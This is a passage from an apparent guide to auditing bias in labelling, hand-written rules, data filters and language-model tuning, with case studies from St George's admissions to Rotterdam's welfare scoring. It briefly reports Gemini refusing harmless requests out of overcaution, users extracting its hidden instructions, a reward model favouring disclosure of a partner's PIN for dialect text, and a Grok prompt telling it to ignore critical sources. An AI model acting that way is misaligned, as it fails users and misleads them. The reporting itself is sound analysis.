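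For harmless posts in African American English, the corresponding correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The researchers had expected white annotators to find these posts more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Only 13% of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. In a second study with 571 posts, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist.

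More recent work also suggests that a person's background only weakly predicts how they will label. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about American elections, annotators further to the right were more likely to label a post as hate speech, but the correlation was only about 0.14. In Sap and colleagues' study, conservatives were less likely to see racism in prejudiced posts, so even the direction of the effect depends on the material. *Who and What?* (2026) compared many characteristics of annotators and found only two that predicted toxicity ratings in all three divisions of its data: whether the annotator thought the post was fine to see and whether they wanted it removed. Both are nearly the same as asking whether the post is toxic. Annotators' race, age and politics predicted their ratings less consistently.

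A developer therefore cannot assume that recruiting a demographically balanced group of labellers will remove the bias. For posts in African American English, it makes more sense to recruit people who know the dialect, whatever their race.

### Settling disagreements

Annotators often disagree, but most training examples carry only one label, so developers commonly take a majority vote. Suppose 20% of annotators belong to a group that reads a certain phrase as friendly, and everyone else reads it as an insult. The developer picks five annotators at random for each item. The group's reading wins only if at least three of the five are members, which happens with probability

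10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.058

About 94% of the items will therefore carry the label "insult". In the finished dataset, they look exactly like items on which everybody agreed.

| Annotators per item | Chance that at least one is a member | Chance that members are the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 67% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 91% | 1.2% |

Adding annotators reduces ordinary error, but here it makes the group even less likely to decide a label. Voting also exaggerates the majority view when the majority is less united. If the other annotators call the phrase an insult only 70% of the time, 44% of all individual answers are "friendly", but the vote still labels 61% of the items as insults.

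One alternative is to keep all the votes. The model can then learn that 80% of people find a phrase insulting, rather than that it is an insult. Balagopalan and colleagues trained their models on all 20 answers for each item. This is expensive because each item needs many answers, as a share estimated from three or five is very rough. They paid about $23,800 to have 8,000 items labelled 20 times under each of three sets of instructions, or roughly a dollar per item for each set. Someone must still choose a threshold. If a platform removes every post with a score above 1/2, a score of 0.8 leads to the same decision as a majority vote.

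Another alternative is to model each annotator, or each kind of annotator, and predict how they would label a new item. The operator could then give more weight to the people a post is about. This requires many labels from each person; *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) excluded annotators with fewer than 20. It also requires sensitive information, such as the race, sexuality and politics recorded in that study's datasets. If background predicts labels as weakly as the studies above suggest, such a model may attribute opinions to people that they do not hold. The operator also has to decide openly whose answers count, a choice that goes unnoticed when labels are set by majority vote.

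### Rejecting work

Developers usually check for careless annotators by mixing in questions with known answers. When Yang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how easily a category brought an image to mind, they included 20 such questions and discarded every rating by anyone who did badly on them. Balagopalan and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rating above 98% and gave rejected tasks to someone else.

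These checks are necessary, since some workers click at random, but they can also remove people who disagree for good reasons. If the writer of the answer key thought a friendly greeting in African American English was offensive, annotators who know the dialect would fail the check and their other labels would be discarded. Workers who need a high approval rating also have a reason to guess what the client wants. Yang and colleagues reduced the risk of removing people for reasonable disagreement by checking workers only on categories that were obviously easy or obviously impossible to picture. An investigator should ask for the answer key as well as the instructions, and compare rejection rates between groups of annotators.

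### Models as annotators

Developers increasingly have language models label data, and the model's prompt then serves as the labelling instructions, which can be very brief. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) asked models whether a text was toxic without defining the word, so each model had to rely on whatever it had learned about toxicity.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional than texts in standard American English (by 0.77 points on average) and their writers as less educated (by 0.69 points). All 19 also rated users of the dialect as less hireable, and the difference was significant for 14 of them. Eighteen rated the texts in African American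 English as more toxic, but by only 0.09 points on average, so the bias that Sap and colleagues found in toxicity labels is still present but small in these models. A company that uses them to label job applicants' writing has more reason to worry, because the differences in the professionalism and education ratings are much larger.

A vote among several models would not solve this problem. Voting corrects mistakes that annotators make independently, and nearly all of these models are biased in the same direction.

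More detailed instructions can make a model label more like people do. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) gave models the guidelines that human annotators had used to mark diseases, chemicals and other terms in medical abstracts. A model labelled ten documents, and the researchers compared its answers with the human ones. They had a model explain the most common type of disagreement, write a general rule to prevent it and add the rule to the guidelines. They repeated this until the results stopped improving. Both the original guidelines and the revisions helped, but there was still considerable room for improvement.

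This method treats the human labels as correct. If the original annotators had marked a dialect as offensive, the revised guidelines would probably tell the model to do the same, but an investigator could at least read that assumption in the guidelines. Rerunning a saved prompt on altered texts is much easier than finding the original annotators and asking them to repeat their work.

### Annotators' attitudes or their instructions

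The slurs among ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, and the project's creators failed to filter them out. Workers probably added some stereotypes when they confirmed pictures, but they did not choose the categories, so replacing every worker would not have removed the slurs. Reports about biased labels still often blame the annotators. The Art Newspaper, for example, wrote that the prejudices of ImageNet's low-paid workers were "inevitably reflected" in the system.

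Annotators' attitudes clearly matter when they rate text that is prejudiced against Black people, because racist beliefs strongly predicted those ratings. For text in African American English, the instructions seem to matter more. Changing them lowered the average rating by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Black and white annotators given the same instructions did not differ significantly. Sap and colleagues also note that the creators of some hate-speech datasets chose annotators for their liberal views, and that researchers still found bias against the dialect in some of these datasets. Attitudes and instructions can also act together, because vague instructions leave more room for personal attitudes to affect the ratings.

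The categories and instructions are worth checking first because they apply to every annotator and a developer can change them without recruiting anyone. In the foreign-diploma example, even a diverse and fair-minded new group of reviewers would have passed over the same ten applicants if they had followed an instruction to treat foreign diplomas as incomplete.

### What papers and companies disclose

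Researchers often describe how their datasets were labelled, but unevenly. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to examine dataset papers from major AI conferences, up to 100 per conference each year. Between 2022 and 2024, the share that described guidelines or quality checks rose at several conferences. It was consistently lowest at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Information about the annotators' backgrounds remained "sparse and inconsistent".

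Experts also read 100 of the papers by hand, and a second expert checked the first one's answers. When the researchers rechecked the answers about how each dataset was labelled, 26% were still wrong. Many of the mistakes came from experts taking human-written labels for model-generated ones. If specialists cannot reliably tell from a paper who did the labelling, other readers will struggle too.

*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic language in six languages, shows that fuller disclosure is possible. It lists each of its 17 annotators with their position or course of study and their experience of toxic language. All were students, doctoral candidates or staff, and 11 said they had never been the target of such language. Readers can therefore see whose experience the labels might lack. Such detail is easier to publish for 17 people than for thousands of crowdworkers, but it could identify someone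 in a small team.

No comparable count exists for companies. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train models to judge rule violations using labels that only describe the material, but they found too little public information to prove it. Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, was one of the few examples they could identify. They recommend that developers disclose the exact wording of the questions they ask annotators, which the EU template and California's law don't require.

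An investigator who cannot get the instructions but has a sample of the labelled items may still be able to test the instructions' effect. New annotators could label the sample under two plausible sets of instructions, for example with and without information about each post's dialect. If the company's labels match one set of results much better than the other, that is some evidence of what the company told its annotators, and a good reason to ask for the original wording.

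## Checking the rules, weights and filters that engineers write

Even without annotators, engineers can introduce bias when they choose a model's inputs, set weights and thresholds, or write filters that discard some of the data. Anyone who obtains such a rule can often calculate how it affects a particular person, which is rarely possible with labels. Obtaining the rule is usually harder than doing the calculation, and people who already have the rule do not always read it.

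### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s, staff at St George's in London rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written applications alone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, studied how he and his colleagues chose candidates, then wrote a program to imitate them. He hoped it would save time and treat everyone consistently. In 1979 the school had both the program and its assessors grade that year's applicants, and their grades agreed 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

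The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and birthplaces. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated race discrimination. The Commission found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their race or sex, according to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

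Higher scores were worse for applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's account of the inquiry, a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average. Collier later published a recollection that supports these figures. He had asked an administrator who was entering applications to change the sex and race on one of them. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would lead to an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which would not. The difference of 18 equals the two penalties combined.

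The school had treated the program's agreement with its assessors as proof that the program could replace them. But as the foreign-diploma example showed, agreement with past decisions measures how closely a program copies them, not whether it is fair. If the assessors had unfairly turned away 60 of 2,000 applicants, a program that invited those 60 and copied every other decision would have agreed with the assessors only 97% of the time.

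The agreement rate cannot show whether the program was more or less biased than the people it copied. At 90% to 95% agreement, the program and the assessors differed on 100 to 200 applicants in 2,000, more than the 60 who may have suffered discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson write that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected the bias already there. That is plausible because Franglen modelled the program on the assessors' choices, but confirming it would require a breakdown of the disagreements by race and sex.

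Counting students would not have revealed the problem, because about 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge reports in *Figure it out* (1995) that 37% of the non-Caucasian students, but only 11% of the Caucasian students, had entered through clearing, which fills leftover places after exam results come out. Some of the applicants the program marked down had evidently got in because of good grades. The Commission recommended adding a question about race to the national application form, which would let schools calculate selection rates.

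Some staff had known about the rules for years. Internal reviewers noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the effect was marginal. Collier writes that when the administrator raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Many others who took part in selection did not know what the program contained. After the Commission published its report in February 1988, a minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the findings and revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). The school offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

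### Rotterdam's welfare risk score

A model that learns its own weights still depends on inputs and a threshold that people choose. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used such a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, spent nearly two years obtaining the model. The city handed over the code and the finished model but refused to release the training data. It then accidentally disclosed most of that data in the source code of a file of charts.

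The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The model learned from 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label included honest mistakes. The model used 315 inputs and 500 *decision trees*. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data and assigns a value based on the results, and the model combines the 500 values into a score between 0 and 1. The city treated the top 10% of scores as high risk.

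Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) counts 54 inputs (17% of the total) that recorded caseworkers' impressions. They included whether someone's clothes, make-up or hair were unsuitable for a job application, how well they coped with setbacks, and whether they could influence others. Caseworkers could also write comments, but a hand-written rule converted any comment to 1 and a blank field to 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes.

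Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to receive comments on subjects such as their attitude, and that leaving those fields blank slightly raised the score in one profile it tested. Another input stored language as a number. About half of the people had the code 0, and the city admitted it did not know what 0 meant.

To measure the effect of sex, the reporters ran a paired test on thousands of real records. They made two copies of the data, set everyone in one to male and everyone in the other to female, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the high-risk threshold. Changing only sex from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02, although real women scored only 0.01 higher than real men. Other differences between men and women evidently offset half of the effect.

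Language mattered more. About 20 inputs concerned it, and when the reporters changed all those measuring Dutch proficiency at once, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to exceed the threshold as people with good Dutch. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a typical 30-year-old man who ranks 16,815th on a list where anyone above 27,000 risks investigation. Making him a woman moves him up 4,542 places. Making him a migrant who speaks Arabic but not Dutch instead moves him up 3,396. Living with roommates in a mostly migrant neighbourhood then adds another 5,245, and a caseworker's doubt that he will find work in the city adds 3,290, which takes him past the cut-off.

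Rotterdam removed some inputs from its model in 2021. The following figures show how much the model relied on each input, as a percentage of its reliance on age. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) took them from a letter by the responsible alderman.

| Input | Relative importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city set a language requirement | 15.2 | Yes |
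| Length of current relationship | 12.4 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 10.9 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.9 | Yes |
| Language requirement met | 4.2 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.8 | Yes |

The city deleted sex but kept a mother's age at first childbirth, which can reveal that a person is a woman and had been more important to the model than sex. Van Schie and colleagues argue that anyone who had read the list with the history of Dutch welfare policy in mind could have predicted the bias before the model went into use. They also note that the list lacked information such as how much money a person received and whether they met the conditions for it.

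Reading the list would not have revealed the problem with age, the input the model relied on most. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when it needed about 880 to match the city's welfare population.

The threshold was another human choice. A cut-off based on rank flags the same number of people however low their risk is, and small changes in its position can affect some groups greatly. When Lighthouse Reports gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, 26% exceeded the threshold calculated from the training data. Nearly 50% exceeded a lower threshold that the reporters estimated for the city's whole welfare population. (Amsterdam had to choose a threshold for its own welfare-fraud model too.)

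These tests show that sex and language changed people's scores. Rotterdam withheld the labels, so the tests cannot determine whether the flagged groups broke the rules more often. Even if released, the labels would have been hard to interpret, because some past investigations began with anonymous tips or with checks on a whole category of people, such as all the young men in one neighbourhood.

The model's accuracy did little to justify these disparities. Rotterdam's evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but a modest gain is a weak reason to search people's homes. The city accepted the reporters' findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed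 the inputs four times before it suspended the model.

### Race coefficients in kidney medicine

Medical formulas can contain a rule about race in plain sight. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The result is the *estimated glomerular filtration rate* (eGFR), and a lower number means worse kidneys. For a man with a raised creatinine level, measured in milligrams per decilitre, a widely used equation from 2009 called CKD-EPI was

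eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.159 if the patient is Black

An older equation, MDRD, multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.210, according to HCPLive (2026). Statisticians estimated these multipliers from patient data, but people chose to include a term for race in the equations.

The multiplier made the most difference to patients near a cut-off. In the United States, people can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Without the multiplier, a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 has an eGFR of 18.0, so he qualifies. If his doctor records him as Black, his eGFR is 20.8 and he does not. His unadjusted eGFR would have to fall to 17.3 (20/1.159) before his waiting time began. If it were falling by 2 points a year, the multiplier would delay that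 start by about 1.4 years.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the race adjustment to 1999, when it was based on studies with few Black patients and a false theory about differences in creatinine levels. The better argument for the adjustment is that a 2021 version of CKD-EPI without race tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else, as the review *CYSTATIN C* reports. An estimate that is too low can also cause harm by leading doctors to diagnose kidney disease in people who do not have it.

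Recent evidence from England weakens this argument but does not refute it. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* compared the equations' estimates with direct measurements in people with moderate kidney disease. Removing the multiplier from the older CKD-EPI equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy in Black participants. The 2021 creatinine equation, however, was less accurate for Black participants than for white ones. There was no evidence of such a difference between ethnic groups for equations that also used cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Adding a second blood marker may therefore do what the race term was meant to do, without classifying patients by race.

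*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes the work of a task force that two American kidney organisations set up in July 2020. The task force recommended the 2021 equation for all US laboratories. In 2022, the national transplant network required race-neutral calculations for new patients. This change didn't help Black patients already on the list, so from January 2023 the network also required hospitals to search old records and give these patients the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral formula. UNOS's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations* sets out the policy.

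Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues measured the effect in a study of 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 people received extra time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. The rate for everyone else did not change significantly.

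Both rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, so the gain for Black candidates did not shrink relative to other groups. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but most would have affected both groups. According to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, the rate rose for Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined afterwards.

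Fewer than one in three Black candidates received the correction. Some had no earlier tests to correct because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others had been tested, but their records were no longer available. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one transplant centre were eligible for a correction, but 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, nine had already died, and only 109 were credited with extra waiting time.

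### Filters on the text that language models learn from

Many of the written rules behind a language model apply before training starts. Developers download far more web text than they want and use filters to discard most of it. A *blocklist* rejects any page that contains a forbidden word. A *quality classifier* is a small model that scores each page, and developers keep only pages that score above a chosen threshold.

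The best-documented blocklist is the one Google used to filter C4, a dataset it built from a 2019 copy of Common Crawl. Google's engineers deleted every page that contained any of the roughly 400 words on the list. Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, had compiled and published the list to keep those words out of its search suggestions. The rule ignored context, so it could delete an article about health or sexuality that used one of the words in an ordinary way.

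In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) grouped a sample of 100,000 rejected pages by subject and found that only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations, using words such as "lesbian" and "gay", were especially likely to be rejected. A manual check found that a substantial minority of these rejected pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

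The audit also estimated each page's dialect from its words. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It therefore kept 58% of pages in African American English and 93.8% of those in White-aligned English, a ratio of 0.62, which is well below the 0.8 threshold that the four-fifths rule sets for job applicants. The method for recognising dialect came from research on tweets, so it may misjudge some web pages, though probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

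Yet C4 would have contained little African American English even without the blocklist. Pages in that dialect made up only 0.07% of the finished dataset, and the removal rates imply that their share would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist. Most of the shortage must therefore come from what people publish on the web, what Common Crawl collects or what the other filters discard. One of those filters kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which may have removed a lot of informal writing.

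Quality classifiers filter text using examples of good text instead of a list of bad words. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to give higher scores to pages that resembled a reference collection including Wikipedia and books. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. It rated articles higher when they came from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores did not follow more obvious standards of quality, such as the factual reliability of a news source.

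In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on pages where website owners described themselves. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and some filters meant to recognise English missed English from certain parts of the world. A developer who wants to remove only badly written pages may therefore also remove pages by people in particular occupations or countries.

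Newer filters often rely on another language model to judge quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a dataset released in 2024, Hugging Face used Llama 3 to rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. It trained a classifier on the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which removed 92% of the text. As intended, models trained on the remaining text scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. To check the filter, an investigator would need both the wording of the prompt given to Llama 3 and the threshold.

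*The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering with a quality classifier improved models' test results but did not necessarily make them better at predicting the high-quality text used as the standard. The filter apparently favours some kinds of good text over others, so "quality" is a poor defence for a filter that excludes one group's writing more than another's.

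Also in 2025, Stranisci and Hardmeier published *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They used 55 technical reports on language models to identify the filters applied against harmful content, then tested how these filters affected text about groups vulnerable to discrimination. The filters reduced harmful content but made these groups even less represented in the remaining text. The problem with C4's blocklist therefore extends beyond one old dataset.

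Dropping the filters would create other problems. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models on differently filtered text for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Removing toxic pages made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. A company might therefore want different training text for a model that moderates comments than for one that writes children's stories.

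These audits measured only what the filters removed. None of them traced a deleted page to an unfair decision about a person. An investigator who has the filter can easily repeat the measurement by running the filter on writing from several groups and comparing the share it rejects from each.

### The case for written rules

Hand-written rules have an advantage over learned weights because people can read, test and change them. IEEE Spectrum attributes the finding against St George's to this advantage. Discrimination was widespread in British universities at the time, but the Commission could point to a program that verifiably gave women and people with non-European names worse scores. Selectors who did the same in their heads would have left much weaker evidence.

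The effect of one input is harder to state for a learned model like Rotterdam's. Its trees can ask men and women different questions, so being male may raise one person's score and lower another's. Reporters could test the model only by running thousands of altered records through it. With the kidney equations, anyone could see the number at fault, divide it out and work out when each patient should have qualified. That made it possible to compensate individuals, at least where the old test results still existed. (A system prompt is also easy to read, but a language model may not follow it.)

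A rule that anyone can read may still go uncorrected. The race multiplier stood in published equations for about two decades. A simple rule can also have effects that nobody would guess from reading it. C4's full list of forbidden words was public, but it took an audit to discover how much African American English the filter removed.

A Dutch scorecard called the *fraudescorekaart* lasted as long as the kidney multiplier. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes it as a spreadsheet and a short program that more than a hundred municipalities used to rate welfare recipients. The score depended on factors such as working as a taxi driver, living in a low-income neighbourhood and level of education. No scientific evidence supported the weights, and nobody outside had validated the calculations. Reporters obtained the spreadsheet through freedom-of-information requests,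 which let them rebuild it as a web page where readers could enter their own details and see the score.

The scorecard was officially phased out in 2020, but some municipalities kept using other software that contained identical calculations. After the reporters contacted them, four said they would stop.

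## Checking the ratings and instructions that tune language models

A language model makes a poor chatbot before it is tuned. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the untuned Llama 3.1 405B is asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers make the model useful by tuning it on ratings of its answers, and they steer it further with written principles and system prompts. The ratings, principles and prompts can each favour one group's speech or opinions.

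### How ratings become behaviour

Lambert describes the basic method in three steps:

1. The developer trains the language model to follow instructions.
2. The model writes competing answers to many prompts, and people choose the ones they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers. It is usually a language model itself, with a small added part that outputs a single number.
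3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In subjects such as mathematics, developers can reward answers that a program has checked, instead of relying on ratings. Ratings matter most where no such check exists, as with tone and contested opinions.

The standard formula for the second step is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

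P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability P that the rater chooses A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Training minimises −ln P for the answer the rater chose. This penalty is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more.

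The formula puts all answers on one scale, as if raters differed only by chance. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a formal answer and 40% an informal one. The reward model will score the formal answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the idealised result of the third step. Tuning multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the tuning, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the untuned model gave both answers equally often, the tuned one behaves as follows.

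| Strength of tuning (β) | Share of formal answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Strong tuning can therefore silence a minority of raters much as majority voting among annotators does, even though the ratings recorded their preference.

### Scores for African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English. Every model picked the preferred answer less often in the rewritten version. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model favoured a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but the reply "1234" when it was in the dialect.

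The models also scored the rewritten answers lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large. Even when the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models scored answers in mainstream English higher, so a chatbot tuned on their scores would learn not to reply in the user's dialect. Some users may prefer this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English.

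Awkward rewriting may explain part of the effect. Speakers who checked the rules for spelling out pronunciation rated the resulting text 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The researchers also tested the models on 2,365 texts that people had written in the dialect, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. Six models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine preferred the dialect and two showed no significant preference. However, these texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

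*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Ten reward models scored correct answers to reasoning problems written in both standard and African American English. Eight significantly favoured one version overall, but the direction of the preference varied by subject. On average, the models gave higher scores when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in African American English. The effect did not exceed 0.25 in any subject. The two studies provide good evidence that dialect affects reward models' scores, but weaker evidence that the models consistently penalise African American English in natural writing.

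### Identity and opinion

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested the effect of adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of an answer. They trained a Llama 2 reward model on comments from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, using readers' votes as the ratings. When two answers were otherwise identical, the model scored the one beginning "I am a woman" above the one beginning "I am a man" in 90% of cases, and "I am black" above "I am white" in 79%. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse of two different answers reduced the model's accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points.

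The reward models' preferences changed with the training data. Those trained on a collection of machine-written answers from Anthropic gave the highest scores to answers without any statement of identity, and tended to score "I am white" above "I am black". The underlying language models had different preferences before training, but these became similar after training on the same forum ratings. Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias came from the ratings. Their test measures a reward model's sensitivity to an identity cue. It doesn't measure harm to users, because real answers seldom begin with such a cue.

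Reward models can also favour some groups' opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 groups of people. The scores were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across the models (an average correlation of 0.67). Prompts asking the models to take a particular group's view did not overcome their biases.

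In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for OpenAI language models tuned on human feedback. Those models' answers were closest to those of liberal and well-educated Americans. The two studies tested different models, so neither reliably predicts whose opinions a new chatbot will reflect.

### Values from the underlying model

Good ratings may not be enough to remove values that a reward model inherited from the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues used reward models to score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had built two of these reward models from the same ratings. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

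The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts. Those based on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43. The researchers found the same difference in the language models before they were turned into reward models.

They then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. More ratings narrowed the gap between the models in a pair, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Another team's pair still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's training method preserves more of the original model. Kumar and colleagues' reward models converged after far fewer examples, so training on ratings may override some inherited preferences more easily than others. An investigator therefore needs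 to know both where the ratings came from and which model was trained on them.

### Written principles

Human ratings are expensive, so developers also use language models as raters. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one method. Staff wrote a short list of principles, had a language model choose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and trained a reward model on those choices. A badly worded principle can affect every comparison made under it, whereas a careless human rater affects only the comparisons they make.

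Models used as raters also have biases that nobody wrote down. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the traits suggested by tweets. In 83% of instances, the models gave high scores for negative traits more often to tweets in African American English than to those in standard English. Side-by-side comparison amplifies this dialect bias, which matters for tuning because raters usually compare two answers side by side.

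Anthropic has tested whether it matters who writes the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them. Only about half of their list overlapped with the company's own. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias than one trained on the company's list in a test covering nine social characteristics, including race and age, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. All the participants were American, but a chatbot's users may live anywhere.

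### Google's image instructions

A system prompt takes effect without any training. A few employees can change it in minutes, and the change applies to everyone who uses the product.

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and of America's founders, and the images showed people of several races. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and wrongly treated harmless requests as sensitive.

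Google's explanation covers the aim and the failure, but not the wording of the instructions. Some users published what they said were hidden instructions to add genders and ethnicities to requests for pictures of people. Such instructions would fit the results, but the users got the text from the chatbot itself, and chatbots can invent instructions when asked for them.

Image generators often reproduce stereotypes from their training data, and Google was trying to avoid this. In 2022, OpenAI had announced a similar technique for DALL·E 2, which applied when a request for a person did not specify race or gender. A request for a German soldier from 1943 doesn't specify them either, so a written rule of this kind needs an exception for cases where the context already determines who should appear.

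### xAI's tutors and Grok's prompt

xAI employs people it calls tutors to write and rate answers for Grok. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on internal training documents and interviews with current and former workers. The guidance told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and some workers thought the training favoured right-wing views. Elon Musk, who founded the company, says Grok should seek the truth as far as possible and has accused rival companies of making their chatbots "woke". The report documents what xAI told its tutors. It does not establish how far their work changed Grok's answers, because that would require a comparison with a version trained under different guidance.

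The effects of Grok's system prompt are better documented, because xAI itself blamed instructions for three incidents in 2025.

| Month | Instruction | Result | xAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation | Users found the instruction | An employee added it without approval, and xAI removed it |
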